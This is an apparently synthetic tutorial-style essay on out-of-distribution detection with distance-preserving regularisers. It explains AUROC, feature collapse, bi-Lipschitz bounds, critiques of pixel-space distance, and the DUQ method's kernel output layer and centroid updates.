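# Distance-preserving regularisers for out-of-distribution detection with a single deterministic network, and what they cost

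## Out-of-distribution inputs and how their detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A neural network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still return one of those ten when shown a house number, because it has no other outputs. An OOD detector scores each input so that a user can set the high-scoring ones aside or pass them to a person.

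Distance-preserving regularisers are one way to get such a score from a single network. They constrain its layers during training so that inputs that are far apart stay at least somewhat apart inside the network. A large distance from the training data is then a sign that an input is new.

What counts as a different distribution depends on the application, as the benchmark paper *OpenOOD* (2022) notes in its definition. In experiments, researchers use a cruder definition, treating one whole dataset as in-distribution and other datasets that share no classes with it as OOD.

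### Scoring a detector

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the largest is its confidence. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, which takes almost no extra computation. To judge this or any other score, researchers compute it on held-out in-distribution images and on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and check how well it separates the two groups.

The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.3 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives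 1. Some papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten leaves it at 0.89, so it doesn't show where to put a threshold, and a detector with a decent AUROC can still accept most out-of-distribution inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. Using the network's confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 0.850, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

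### The usual test pairs

Much of the research on distance-preserving regularisers relies on a handful of small image datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits |
| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in a hundred classes |
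| SVHN | House numbers from street-view photographs |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small photographs in 200 classes, mostly objects and animals |

Dataset pairs are named with the training set first, so "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to flag the house numbers in SVHN. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair and FashionMNIST against MNIST because earlier work had found both difficult. MNIST against NotMNIST, a set of letters, is much easier.

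They also point out that batch normalisation can accidentally make detection artificially easy. This step, which many networks contain, rescales activations using averages over a batch of images. If those averages come from a test batch made up entirely of OOD images, the whole batch stands out, so the averages have to come from the training data.

Benchmarks further divide OOD data into near and far. For CIFAR-10, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near because their images also show specific objects. It counts digits, textures and scenes as far because they differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning and low-level statistics, so they should be easier to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping.

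In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network detected SVHN more easily than CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, with AUROCs of 94.4%, 89.4% and 88.4% respectively. But for the network that Hein and colleagues trained, SVHN was no easier to detect than CIFAR-100 (85.0% and 85.6%).

The labels "near" and "far" also depend on the training dataset and on the criterion used to assign them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorted datasets by their distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. By that measure, SVHN is far from Tiny ImageNet but only at middle distance from CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness* describes a split based on how hard the data are to detect, so near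 data are hard to detect almost by definition.

When out-of-distribution inputs closely resemble the training data, the right answer can be unclear. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, is hardly wrong to label one a truck with some confidence. The benchmark still counts this as a miss. Curators remove some of this overlap by hand. *OpenOOD*, for example, drops 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images whose content falls under CIFAR-100 classes.

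Detection scores are usually comparable only within a paper, because architectures and training recipes differ between papers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain network scores 0.850 in Hein and colleagues' paper, 0.906 in van Amersfoort and colleagues' and 0.944 in Mukhoti and colleagues'. The differences in architecture and training alone move this baseline by nine points, which is more than most uncertainty methods add.

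### Why confidence is a poor guide far from the data

A classifier consists of a feature extractor followed by an output layer. The feature extractor is everything before the last layer, and it maps an input x to a vector of features h(x). The output layer then computes one number per class, the logit z_k, as the inner product of h(x) with a weight vector for that class. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities:

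p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. Ignoring any constant offset, doubling the features makes the logits 4 and 0 and raises the confidence to 0.98. Multiplying the original features by five raises it to 0.99995. Confidence increases with distance from the decision boundary, the set of points where the two logits are equal. The calculation does not use the location of the training data, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. A point on the "cat" side of the boundary, far beyond every cat in the training set, can therefore get a higher confidence than any of those cats.

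Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, whose nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each of them. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There the logits grow linearly with the multiplier, the gap between the largest and the others widens, and the confidence tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, which seems very likely to hold in a normally trained network.

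They checked the effect on random noise by scaling each image up until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover real images, because pixel values are bounded and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Overconfidence still occurs within those bounds. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images kept a confidence above 95%. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

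That last gap is also why softmax confidence has some use. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that it scores between 75% and 99% AUROC across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add just 1 to 5 points. They argue that a trained network filters for features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image tends to activate these features weakly or in unusual combinations, which lowers the confidence.

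Pearce and colleagues then asked where the remaining failures come from. They trained a network on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four, using both a softmax score and an estimate of how dense the training data are around the input's features. The softmax score averaged 88.4% and the density estimate 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer, and the remaining 7.4 points, up to 100%, to OOD inputs whose features overlap with those of training inputs.

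This accounting assumes the density estimate is good, and a better estimate would attribute some of the 7.4 points to the softmax instead. Still, it suggests that a new output layer alone won't be enough. No output layer can separate two inputs that have the same features. The regularisers are meant to prevent this problem, called feature collapse.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 is uncertain in a different way from a shirt shown to a digit classifier.

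The uncertainty about the 3 is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More training digits won't settle which number the writer meant. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives sensor noise as a typical example, because it would persist however many measurements one collected. The uncertainty about the shirt is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Adding pictures of shirts to the training set and updating the model reduces it.

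OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the softmax output mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty. For a digit that could be a 3 or an 8, a probability of one half on each is a good answer, yet a detector that treats low confidence as novelty will raise a false alarm. To show this, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones. The entropy of the softmax output (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for FashionMNIST clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for the digits. The same OOD input could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data. Standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so this failure rarely shows up in their scores.

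The division is less absolute than it appears in the examples. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its features.

### Ensembles, dropout and the demand for a single pass

The established way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to check whether different networks that all fit the training data make similar predictions for a new input. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions over that distribution. The exact calculation is intractable, so in practice one samples many sets of weights and runs the network once with each. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves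 it on at test time, runs the same input through the network several times, and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the outputs.

A deep ensemble is cruder and usually better. It averages the outputs of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.906 from a single network, 0.933 from five, 0.941 from ten and 0.942 from fifteen. Each extra member needs as much training, memory and test time as a single network, yet the last five raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

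Ensembles also depend on their members disagreeing. The same researchers trained one on "two moons", a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Every member drew nearly the same diagonal line between the crescents, so the ensemble was uncertain along that line and confident everywhere else, however far from the data. They attribute this to the problem's simplicity, and the ensemble did well on CIFAR-10, where members have more room to differ. Still, Liu and colleagues observe that if all the members make the same confident mistake, their average does too.

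Five passes per image may be too many for a car or a phone. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) named the alternatives with one fixed set of weights and one forward pass "deterministic uncertainty methods". Four of them matter most for distance preservation: DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty). DUQ regularises its features by penalising gradients, and the other three by limiting the size of the weight matrices.

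Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey lists these methods as the last of five families, after Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, and approximations to ensembles that need less compute. Gillis and Trappenberg rate OOD detection as "high" for DUQ, DUE, DDU and deep ensembles, "medium to high" for SNGP, and "medium" for dropout.

These ratings favour methods that run once per input, but they call for caution because they have only three levels and pool studies with different architectures and datasets. The main evidence for the "high" rating comes from the DDU paper itself. Gillis and Trappenberg add that a single network represents only one of the many solutions that training could have reached, so it misses any uncertainty due to differences between those solutions.

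### Stretching and merging distances

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between any two inputs. If the constant is 2, two inputs at distance 3 have outputs at most 6 apart. These factors multiply across layers, so ten layers that each have a constant of 2 can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 1,024.

A layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix stretches or shrinks space by fixed factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

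A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a map can stretch distances, but it doesn't prevent two points from merging. For example, let W be the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 0. Its singular values are 0.5 and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5. The points (0, 0) and (2, 0) start 2 apart and end 1 apart. The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) also start 2 apart, but W maps both to (0, 0).

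A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x) alone. With g(x) = Wx, the block now multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 1, so the points (0, 0) and (0, 2) stay 2 apart. The two points would still merge if W multiplied the second coordinate by −1, because adding the input would make that coordinate 0 for both.

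## Feature collapse and the case for preserving distances

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps distinct inputs to the same or nearly the same features. It matters most for OOD detection when one input is familiar and the other is new. If a cat x and a house number x′ have the same feature vector, h(x) = h(x′), no score based on the features can separate them. A near match can also be a problem. If the two vectors are 0.01 apart and the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the scores differ by at most 0.01, and the ordinary variation in scores among cats will probably hide that difference.

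van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced DUE, show this happening in two dimensions. They trained a classifier on two blobs of points in the plane and plotted where it sent a grid of unrelated points. The unconstrained network flattened the plane onto a single line. One grid point, marked with a star, started in an empty region and landed on top of one of the classes.

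### Why training merges inputs

A classifier only has to separate its training classes. Liu and colleagues point out that the training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so training stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes. Changes in other directions don't lower the loss, and the network can become almost insensitive to them.

Some output layers encourage feature collapse more directly. DUE builds on deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process (a model that predicts from the similarity between inputs) on top of the features. Its training loss contains the term log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarity of every pair of training inputs and σ² is the noise level. For two inputs with similarity k and a noise level of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It equals 1.21 when the features are far apart (k = 0) and 0.21 when they coincide (k = 1), so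 pulling features together lowers this term. The term contains only training inputs, so it affects new inputs only through the network weights that training and new inputs share.

Poor out-of-distribution detection doesn't prove that the features have collapsed, because the score used for detection may be the cause. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues put two older deep-kernel output layers on VGG-19, an image network without residual connections. Both models classified CIFAR-10 with almost 94% accuracy. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, one had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, and the other had 0.876.

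In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to tell in-distribution features from OOD features. They gave it labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from images of other classes was more than five points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some inputs that a linear one can't.

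They also trained a ResNet-18, which has residual connections, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. The features of dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance, a common score that measures the distance to the nearest class mean and adjusts for how much the features vary in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without using any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the residual connections alone did not prevent the overlap.

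### Invariance, smoothness and neural collapse

A classifier should often map different inputs to the same features. A photograph of a cat shifted by two pixels still shows the same cat, and a network that gives both versions the same features will generalise better. This invariance is mathematically the same as collapse, since in both cases h(x) = h(x′) for two different inputs. They differ only in whether the change from x to x′ matters to the user.

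Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, account for this by assuming a distance between inputs that is positive only when the inputs differ in meaning. The shifted cat is then at distance zero from the original, so merging the two doesn't count as collapse. Applying this definition still requires someone to specify such a distance.

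Collapse is also different from a lack of smoothness. The constant function h(x) = c is perfectly smooth but completely collapsed. The function h(x) = 1000x never merges two points, but it magnifies noise a thousandfold.

Neural collapse is a different phenomenon from feature collapse, despite the similar name. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes what happens when training continues long after the network has learned to classify its training images. The features of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible, so three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The output layer's weights line up with the means, and the classifier ends up picking the class with the nearest mean.

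Jimenez and Katzfuss measure the shrinkage by dividing the variance within classes by the total variance, and treat features as collapsed when this ratio is below 0.2. Suppose a network has a single feature, with two cats at 0.9 and 1.1 and two dogs at −0.9 and −1.1. The variance within classes is 0.01 and the total variance is 1.01, so the ratio is about 0.01.

That ratio does not determine where the network would map a mouse. A mouse mapped to 0 would be far from both clusters and easy to detect, but one mapped to 1 would be impossible to detect. Neural collapse concerns training images of the same class, while the collapse that ruins OOD detection involves inputs the network has never seen. The two are still related, because complete neural collapse would give two quite different cats identical features, which already breaks any rule that distinct inputs must stay apart.

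The evidence on whether neural collapse hurts detection is mixed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Haas and colleagues that features close to neural collapse separate OOD inputs less well, but it also cites a detector that exploits the regular geometry of neural collapse. The paper distinguishes neural collapse from dimensional collapse, where the features use fewer dimensions than are available. The DUE example, in which a plane became a line, is a case of dimensional collapse.

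### An irrelevant reading of 1,000

In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues use a toy problem to show why the training data can't determine which differences matter. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier uses only x₁.

The input (1, 1000) is out-of-distribution because its second number is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. A feature extractor that has learned h(x) = x₁ maps it to 1, the same value it gives the ordinary input (1, 0), so no detector that uses only that feature can tell the two apart.

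Whether the network should take an extreme value of x₂ into account depends on what the features measure. If x₁ and x₂ are medical readings, it should, because a patient with such an extreme value needs a doctor's attention even if the reading never helped to predict the label. If x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so someone who knows what the numbers mean has to decide.

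The example also shows why sensitivity can conflict with accuracy. Suppose there are a hundred irrelevant numbers instead of one, and the features keep all of them at full size. Each number contributes 2, on average, to the squared distance between two random inputs, so the one that determines the label contributes 2 out of 202, about 1%. A classifier that compares inputs by distance will mostly be comparing irrelevant numbers, and any classifier trained on limited data can mistake a chance correlation between one of those numbers and the label for a real pattern.

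Shrinking the irrelevant numbers to a tenth of their size reduces their combined contribution to the average squared distance to 2, the same as that of x₁. A reading of 1,000 still moves the features by 100, which is easy to detect. But a reading of 5, which would be alarming in most medical tests, moves them by only 0.5, less than the ordinary variation in x₁. Weak sensitivity therefore catches gross abnormalities with little loss of accuracy, but catching subtler ones requires stronger sensitivity, which reduces accuracy more.

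The loss of accuracy in real networks can be modest. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy for DUQ without its gradient penalty and 93.2% with it. They suggest building known invariances into the network, as convolutional layers do for image shifts, so that the penalty doesn't counteract them.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual way to ask for both sensitivity and smoothness is the bi-Lipschitz condition. It requires two constants, 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that for every pair of inputs x and x′

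L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between inputs and ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ is the distance between their features. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart.

The lower bound makes the features sensitive to differences between inputs. Two inputs at a positive distance can't have the same features, so a constant function violates the bound for every positive L₁. The upper bound makes the features smooth, which stops slight noise from moving a familiar image's features far from those of the training data and causing a false alarm.

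In practice, the ratio of the two constants matters more than their individual values. Multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both L₁ and L₂ by ten but changes nothing of interest. An L₁ of 0.000001 with an L₂ of 1 formally satisfies the condition, but it allows different inputs to be mapped so close together that a detector couldn't use the difference.

Suppose a new input is at least a distance D from every training input, and a familiar test input is within d₀ of at least one. The new input's features are then at least L₁D from all the training features, and the familiar input's features are at most L₂d₀ from the nearest ones. Distance to the nearest training features is guaranteed to rank the two inputs correctly if L₁D > L₂d₀, that is, if D/d₀ > L₂/L₁. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the new input has to be more than four times as far from the training data as the familiar one. If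 it is closer than that, the ranking may still be correct, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

For images, no useful network can satisfy the condition on every possible input. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while the network that DUE uses has 640 features. Any continuous function that maps a 3,072-dimensional region to 640 dimensions must give some different inputs the same features. Liu and colleagues accept this and aim for approximate preservation. They add that strict preservation would probably be undesirable anyway, because it pushes the network towards copying its input. The lower bound can still hold on a lower-dimensional set, such as the images that cameras produce, but an OOD input may well lie outside that set.

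### The argument in four premises

The case for these methods can be written as four premises:

1. If a network gives a new input the same features as a familiar one, no score based on the features can tell them apart.
2. A regulariser can stop this from happening by keeping the features of distant inputs apart.
3. The distance that the regulariser preserves is larger for new inputs than for familiar ones.
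4. An output layer can turn distance from the training features into an uncertainty score.

If all four hold, a single network can detect OOD inputs in one forward pass.

Premise 1 is mathematical and hard to dispute, though only experiments can show how often trained networks collapse. Postels and colleagues also say that collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible. Avoiding collapse is therefore necessary, but this doesn't show that distances must be preserved, since a network can keep inputs distinct while distorting the distances between them.

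A theorem shows that a regulariser can prevent collapse in residual networks whose features have as many dimensions as their inputs. Ordinary networks reduce the number of dimensions, so whether the result carries over to them has to be tested experimentally. There is also a mathematical result for output layers. In an exact Gaussian process with the usual similarity function, the variance rises to a maximum as features move away from all the training features. Practical methods only approximate this process, so they need testing too.

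That leaves the claim that the preserved distance tracks novelty. It is empirical, and most of the dispute is about it.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why distance matters. They treat prediction as a game against nature, in which nature may choose any labels for inputs outside the training domain. The best worst-case strategy is to trust the classifier for inputs inside the domain and assign equal probability to every class for inputs outside it. When it's unclear whether an input is in the domain, the model should mix the two predictions, weighted by the probability of each case. For example, suppose a ten-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an image that has a 0.7 probability of being in the domain. The mixed prediction for "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

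This shows that a model needs the probability that an input belongs to the training domain. Liu and colleagues then argue informally that getting this probability requires a good notion of distance from the training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty. But a classifier trained on labelled examples of the right OOD inputs could estimate the probability without measuring distance. The worst-case assumption is also severe, as they acknowledge. An unfamiliar image of a pickup truck, for example, is far from the worst case for a model trained on trucks.

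Their formal definition is also flawed because it measures an input's distance from the training data as the average distance to all of it. Suppose the training inputs sit at −10, 0 and 10 on a line. A new input at 5 has an average distance of 8.3, while the training input at 10 has an average distance of 10, so the training input counts as more novel. Using the distance to the nearest training inputs avoids this problem, and the Gaussian process in SNGP behaves more like this nearest-input distance than like the average.

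### Which distance?

The bi-Lipschitz condition is defined relative to a distance d. In practice, spectral normalisation uses the Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.

It is easy to find pairs of images for which pixel distance gives the wrong answer. Suppose a "1" is drawn as a vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, in white (value 1) on black (value 0). Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and another 20 on, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3, though the digit is still a 1. Adding a horizontal bar of eight pixels at the top of the original line makes it a 7, but the distance is only √8, or about 2.8. A detector for a network trained without 7s should flag the 7 and accept the shifted 1, but pixel distance places the shifted 1 farther from the original.

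Photographs have the same problem. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves it by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, without changing what it shows.

An even simpler counterexample is the average of all the training photographs, a featureless blur that belongs to no class. By pixel distance, the blur is typically closer to the training photographs than they are to one another, because its mean squared distance to them is half the mean squared distance between two photographs drawn at random. This holds for any dataset, since the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

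Liu and colleagues recognise this problem. They define distance awareness using a "suitable" metric on the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on which they take real data to lie. For sentences, they suggest measuring similarity in meaning instead of counting changed words. They also point out that surface distance can be large when noise changes many pixels but not the meaning of an image, and small when adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

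The argument for preserving distances works only if d means the same thing in both of its claims, that the regulariser preserves d and that d tracks novelty. It is easy to read d as pixel distance in the first claim and as semantic distance in the second. The second claim is close to true by definition if the metric is a suitable one, but the regulariser bounds distances between pixels, or between whatever numbers represent the input.

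Liu and colleagues try to close this gap with a proposition showing that a network that preserves surface distance also preserves semantic distance to some degree, with looser constants. Let ρ be the semantic distance between two inputs divided by their surface distance. A network that satisfies the condition for surface distance with constants L₁ and L₂ then satisfies it for semantic distance with constants L₁/ρ and L₂/ρ.

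But ρ differs from pair to pair. Suppose the semantic distance is 0.1 between the two 1s and 5 between the 1 and the 7. Then ρ is about 0.016 for the first pair and 1.8 for the second, so the constants differ by a factor of more than 100. If the constants may vary freely between pairs, the condition requires only that distinct inputs have distinct features. This rules out exact collapse but doesn't ensure that more novel inputs end up further away.

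Postels and colleagues object more bluntly that Euclidean distance isn't meaningful for high-dimensional data such as images. They offer this as a hypothesis for why stronger regularisation didn't reliably improve detection in their experiments, and they don't test it separately. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues concede part of the point. They call distance in input space "less meaningful" for images and give this as their reason for using a feature extractor, but they then constrain the extractor to respect that same distance.

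This is less contradictory than it sounds because the bounds are loose. If L₂ is a hundred times L₁, the network can stretch the differences that matter for its task up to a hundred times more than those that don't. The lower bound on pixel distance then keeps inputs from merging, while training largely determines which inputs end up close together. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the benefit as a balance between discarding information and keeping it. They report, with some surprise, that SNGP improves detection even on images and text, where surface distance and meaning seem to correspond least.

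But this defence weakens the argument it is meant to support. As the bounds loosen, the order of distances depends more on what the network happened to learn and less on the guarantee. The guarantee is strongest for inputs that differ greatly from everything in the training set, such as the reading of 1,000. It helps little with an image of a dog shown to a network trained on cats.

### Whether far means unfamiliar

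Li and colleagues reject the whole approach of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. They argue that a feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, whereas the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. In their view, no change of score will remove this mismatch.

They identify two kinds of error. The first is overlap, as with the cats and dogs, where the features lack the information needed. The second comes from irrelevant features. The features contain the information, but a distance that adds up all of them obscures it by including directions unrelated to the difference.

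To measure the second kind, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and compared the Mahalanobis distance on all the features with the same distance on a smaller set of directions, chosen using the OOD data. The smaller set raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of several sizes after seeing the results. More importantly, the directions that worked best for detecting unfamiliar ImageNet-style objects made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. So one can't know which directions to keep without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

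Li and colleagues didn't test networks trained with distance-preserving regularisers, so we have to infer how far their argument applies to them. The overlap error is the one the regularisers are designed to reduce. If the lower bound holds between a dog and every cat, the dog's features can't coincide with any cat's, but they can still lie among the cats' features. Two photographs of cats, one black on a sofa and one white on grass, may differ more in their pixels than the first cat and a dog in the same pose. A network that preserves these distances will put the dog closer to the first cat than the second cat is.

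A regulariser that enforces sensitivity could even worsen the irrelevant-feature error, because it makes the network keep differences that classification would have discarded, whether or not they matter. Some may be relevant, like the medical reading, and others irrelevant, like the temperature on the distant planet. While an ordinary network discards too much information, a strongly regularised one may measure distance along too many irrelevant directions.

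Li and colleagues also argue more generally that the user decides what counts as OOD, which applies equally to regularised networks. Every new photograph differs from every training photograph in some way, but only some of the differences matter to the user. They imagine a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but a thousand breeds of dog and only ten of cat. A model that learned how common each breed is would treat a typical dog as a hundred times more unusual than a typical cat. This would be correct about breeds but useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

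Distance-preserving regularisers may work despite this, because a rule of thumb can raise the AUROC even if it is wrong for many individual pairs. House numbers may differ from animals in enough ways that keeping almost any of the differences helps. The linear test that Li and colleagues used for overlap could check this. Running it on the same architecture with and without the regulariser would show whether the regularised features contain more of the information that separates new inputs from old, regardless of which score is used.

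## Enforcing sensitivity with a gradient penalty

DUQ, the oldest of the four methods, encourages sensitivity by adding a term to the training loss that is large when small changes in the input barely affect the output. DUQ combines this term with an unusual output layer, which classifies an image by its distance from each class's central point.

### A classifier that measures distances

van Amersfoort and colleagues built DUQ on radial basis function (RBF) networks, a design that predates deep learning. Researchers tried these networks on images in the 1990s but soon switched to softmax because RBF networks were hard to train. DUQ keeps their basic design and changes how they learn.

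The feature extractor is an ordinary image network, such as a ResNet, without its last layer. It maps an input x to a vector of features h(x). For each class c, a learned weight matrix W_c turns these features into a vector of n numbers. Each class also has a centroid e_c, which is an average of the vectors W_c h(x) over training images of that class. A kernel then measures how close an input comes to the centroid:

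K_c(x) = exp( −(1/n) ‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / 2σ² )

The kernel equals 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ. When σ is 0.1, 2σ² is 0.02. If the n numbers have a mean squared distance of 0.01 from the centroid, the kernel is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Doubling the distance raises the mean square to 0.04 and lowers the kernel to exp(−2), or 0.14. Tripling the original distance lowers the kernel to 0.01.

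DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and treats the prediction as uncertain when that value is small. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the uncertainty as 1 − max K_c. An image with kernel values of 0.61 for cat, 0.14 for dog and 0.01 for bird is therefore classified as a cat with an uncertainty of 0.39. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values don't have to add up to 1. An image far from every centroid can get 0.01 for all three classes, so the network can reject all of them.

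The separate weight matrices let the network ignore a feature for one class while using it for another. Beak shape may be irrelevant to recognising cats, for example, but the shared features must retain it as long as the bird matrix uses it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues included these matrices partly to reduce feature collapse.

A low kernel value can also come from ambiguity. Suppose the training set contains many identical smudged digits, half labelled 3 and half labelled 8. DUQ's loss on these digits is lowest when their kernel values for 3 and 8 are both 0.5, which gives an uncertainty of 0.5. An unfamiliar image whose largest kernel value is 0.5 gets the same score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

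### The loss and the moving centroids

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one image is

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

If the image above is a cat, the cat term is −log 0.61 = 0.50. The dog term adds −log(1 − 0.14) = 0.15 and the bird term adds 0.01, for a total of 0.66. Training lowers this total by moving the image closer to the cat centroid and further from the other two.

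This loss also solves one of the old training problems. The kernel is almost flat far from a centroid, so a loss that used K_c directly would have almost no gradient for a badly misplaced image. But −log K_c is the mean squared distance divided by 2σ², so the gradient towards the correct centroid grows with distance.

The other old problem was that the centroids were unstable. DUQ doesn't train them by gradient descent. Instead, it keeps a running count n_c of the images in each class and a running sum m_c of their vectors. After each batch it updates both and divides:

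n_c ← γ n_c + (1 − γ) × (number of images of class c in the batch)

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of their vectors W_c h(x))

e_c = m_c / n_c

The momentum γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose γ is 0.99, the running count is 10 and one coordinate of the centroid is 0.5, so the running sum is 5. The next batch has ten images of the class, and their average in that coordinate is 0.7. The count stays at 10, the sum becomes 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 7 = 5.02, and the centroid moves to 0.502. A batch with no images of the class shrinks the count and the sum by the same factor, so the centroid does not move.

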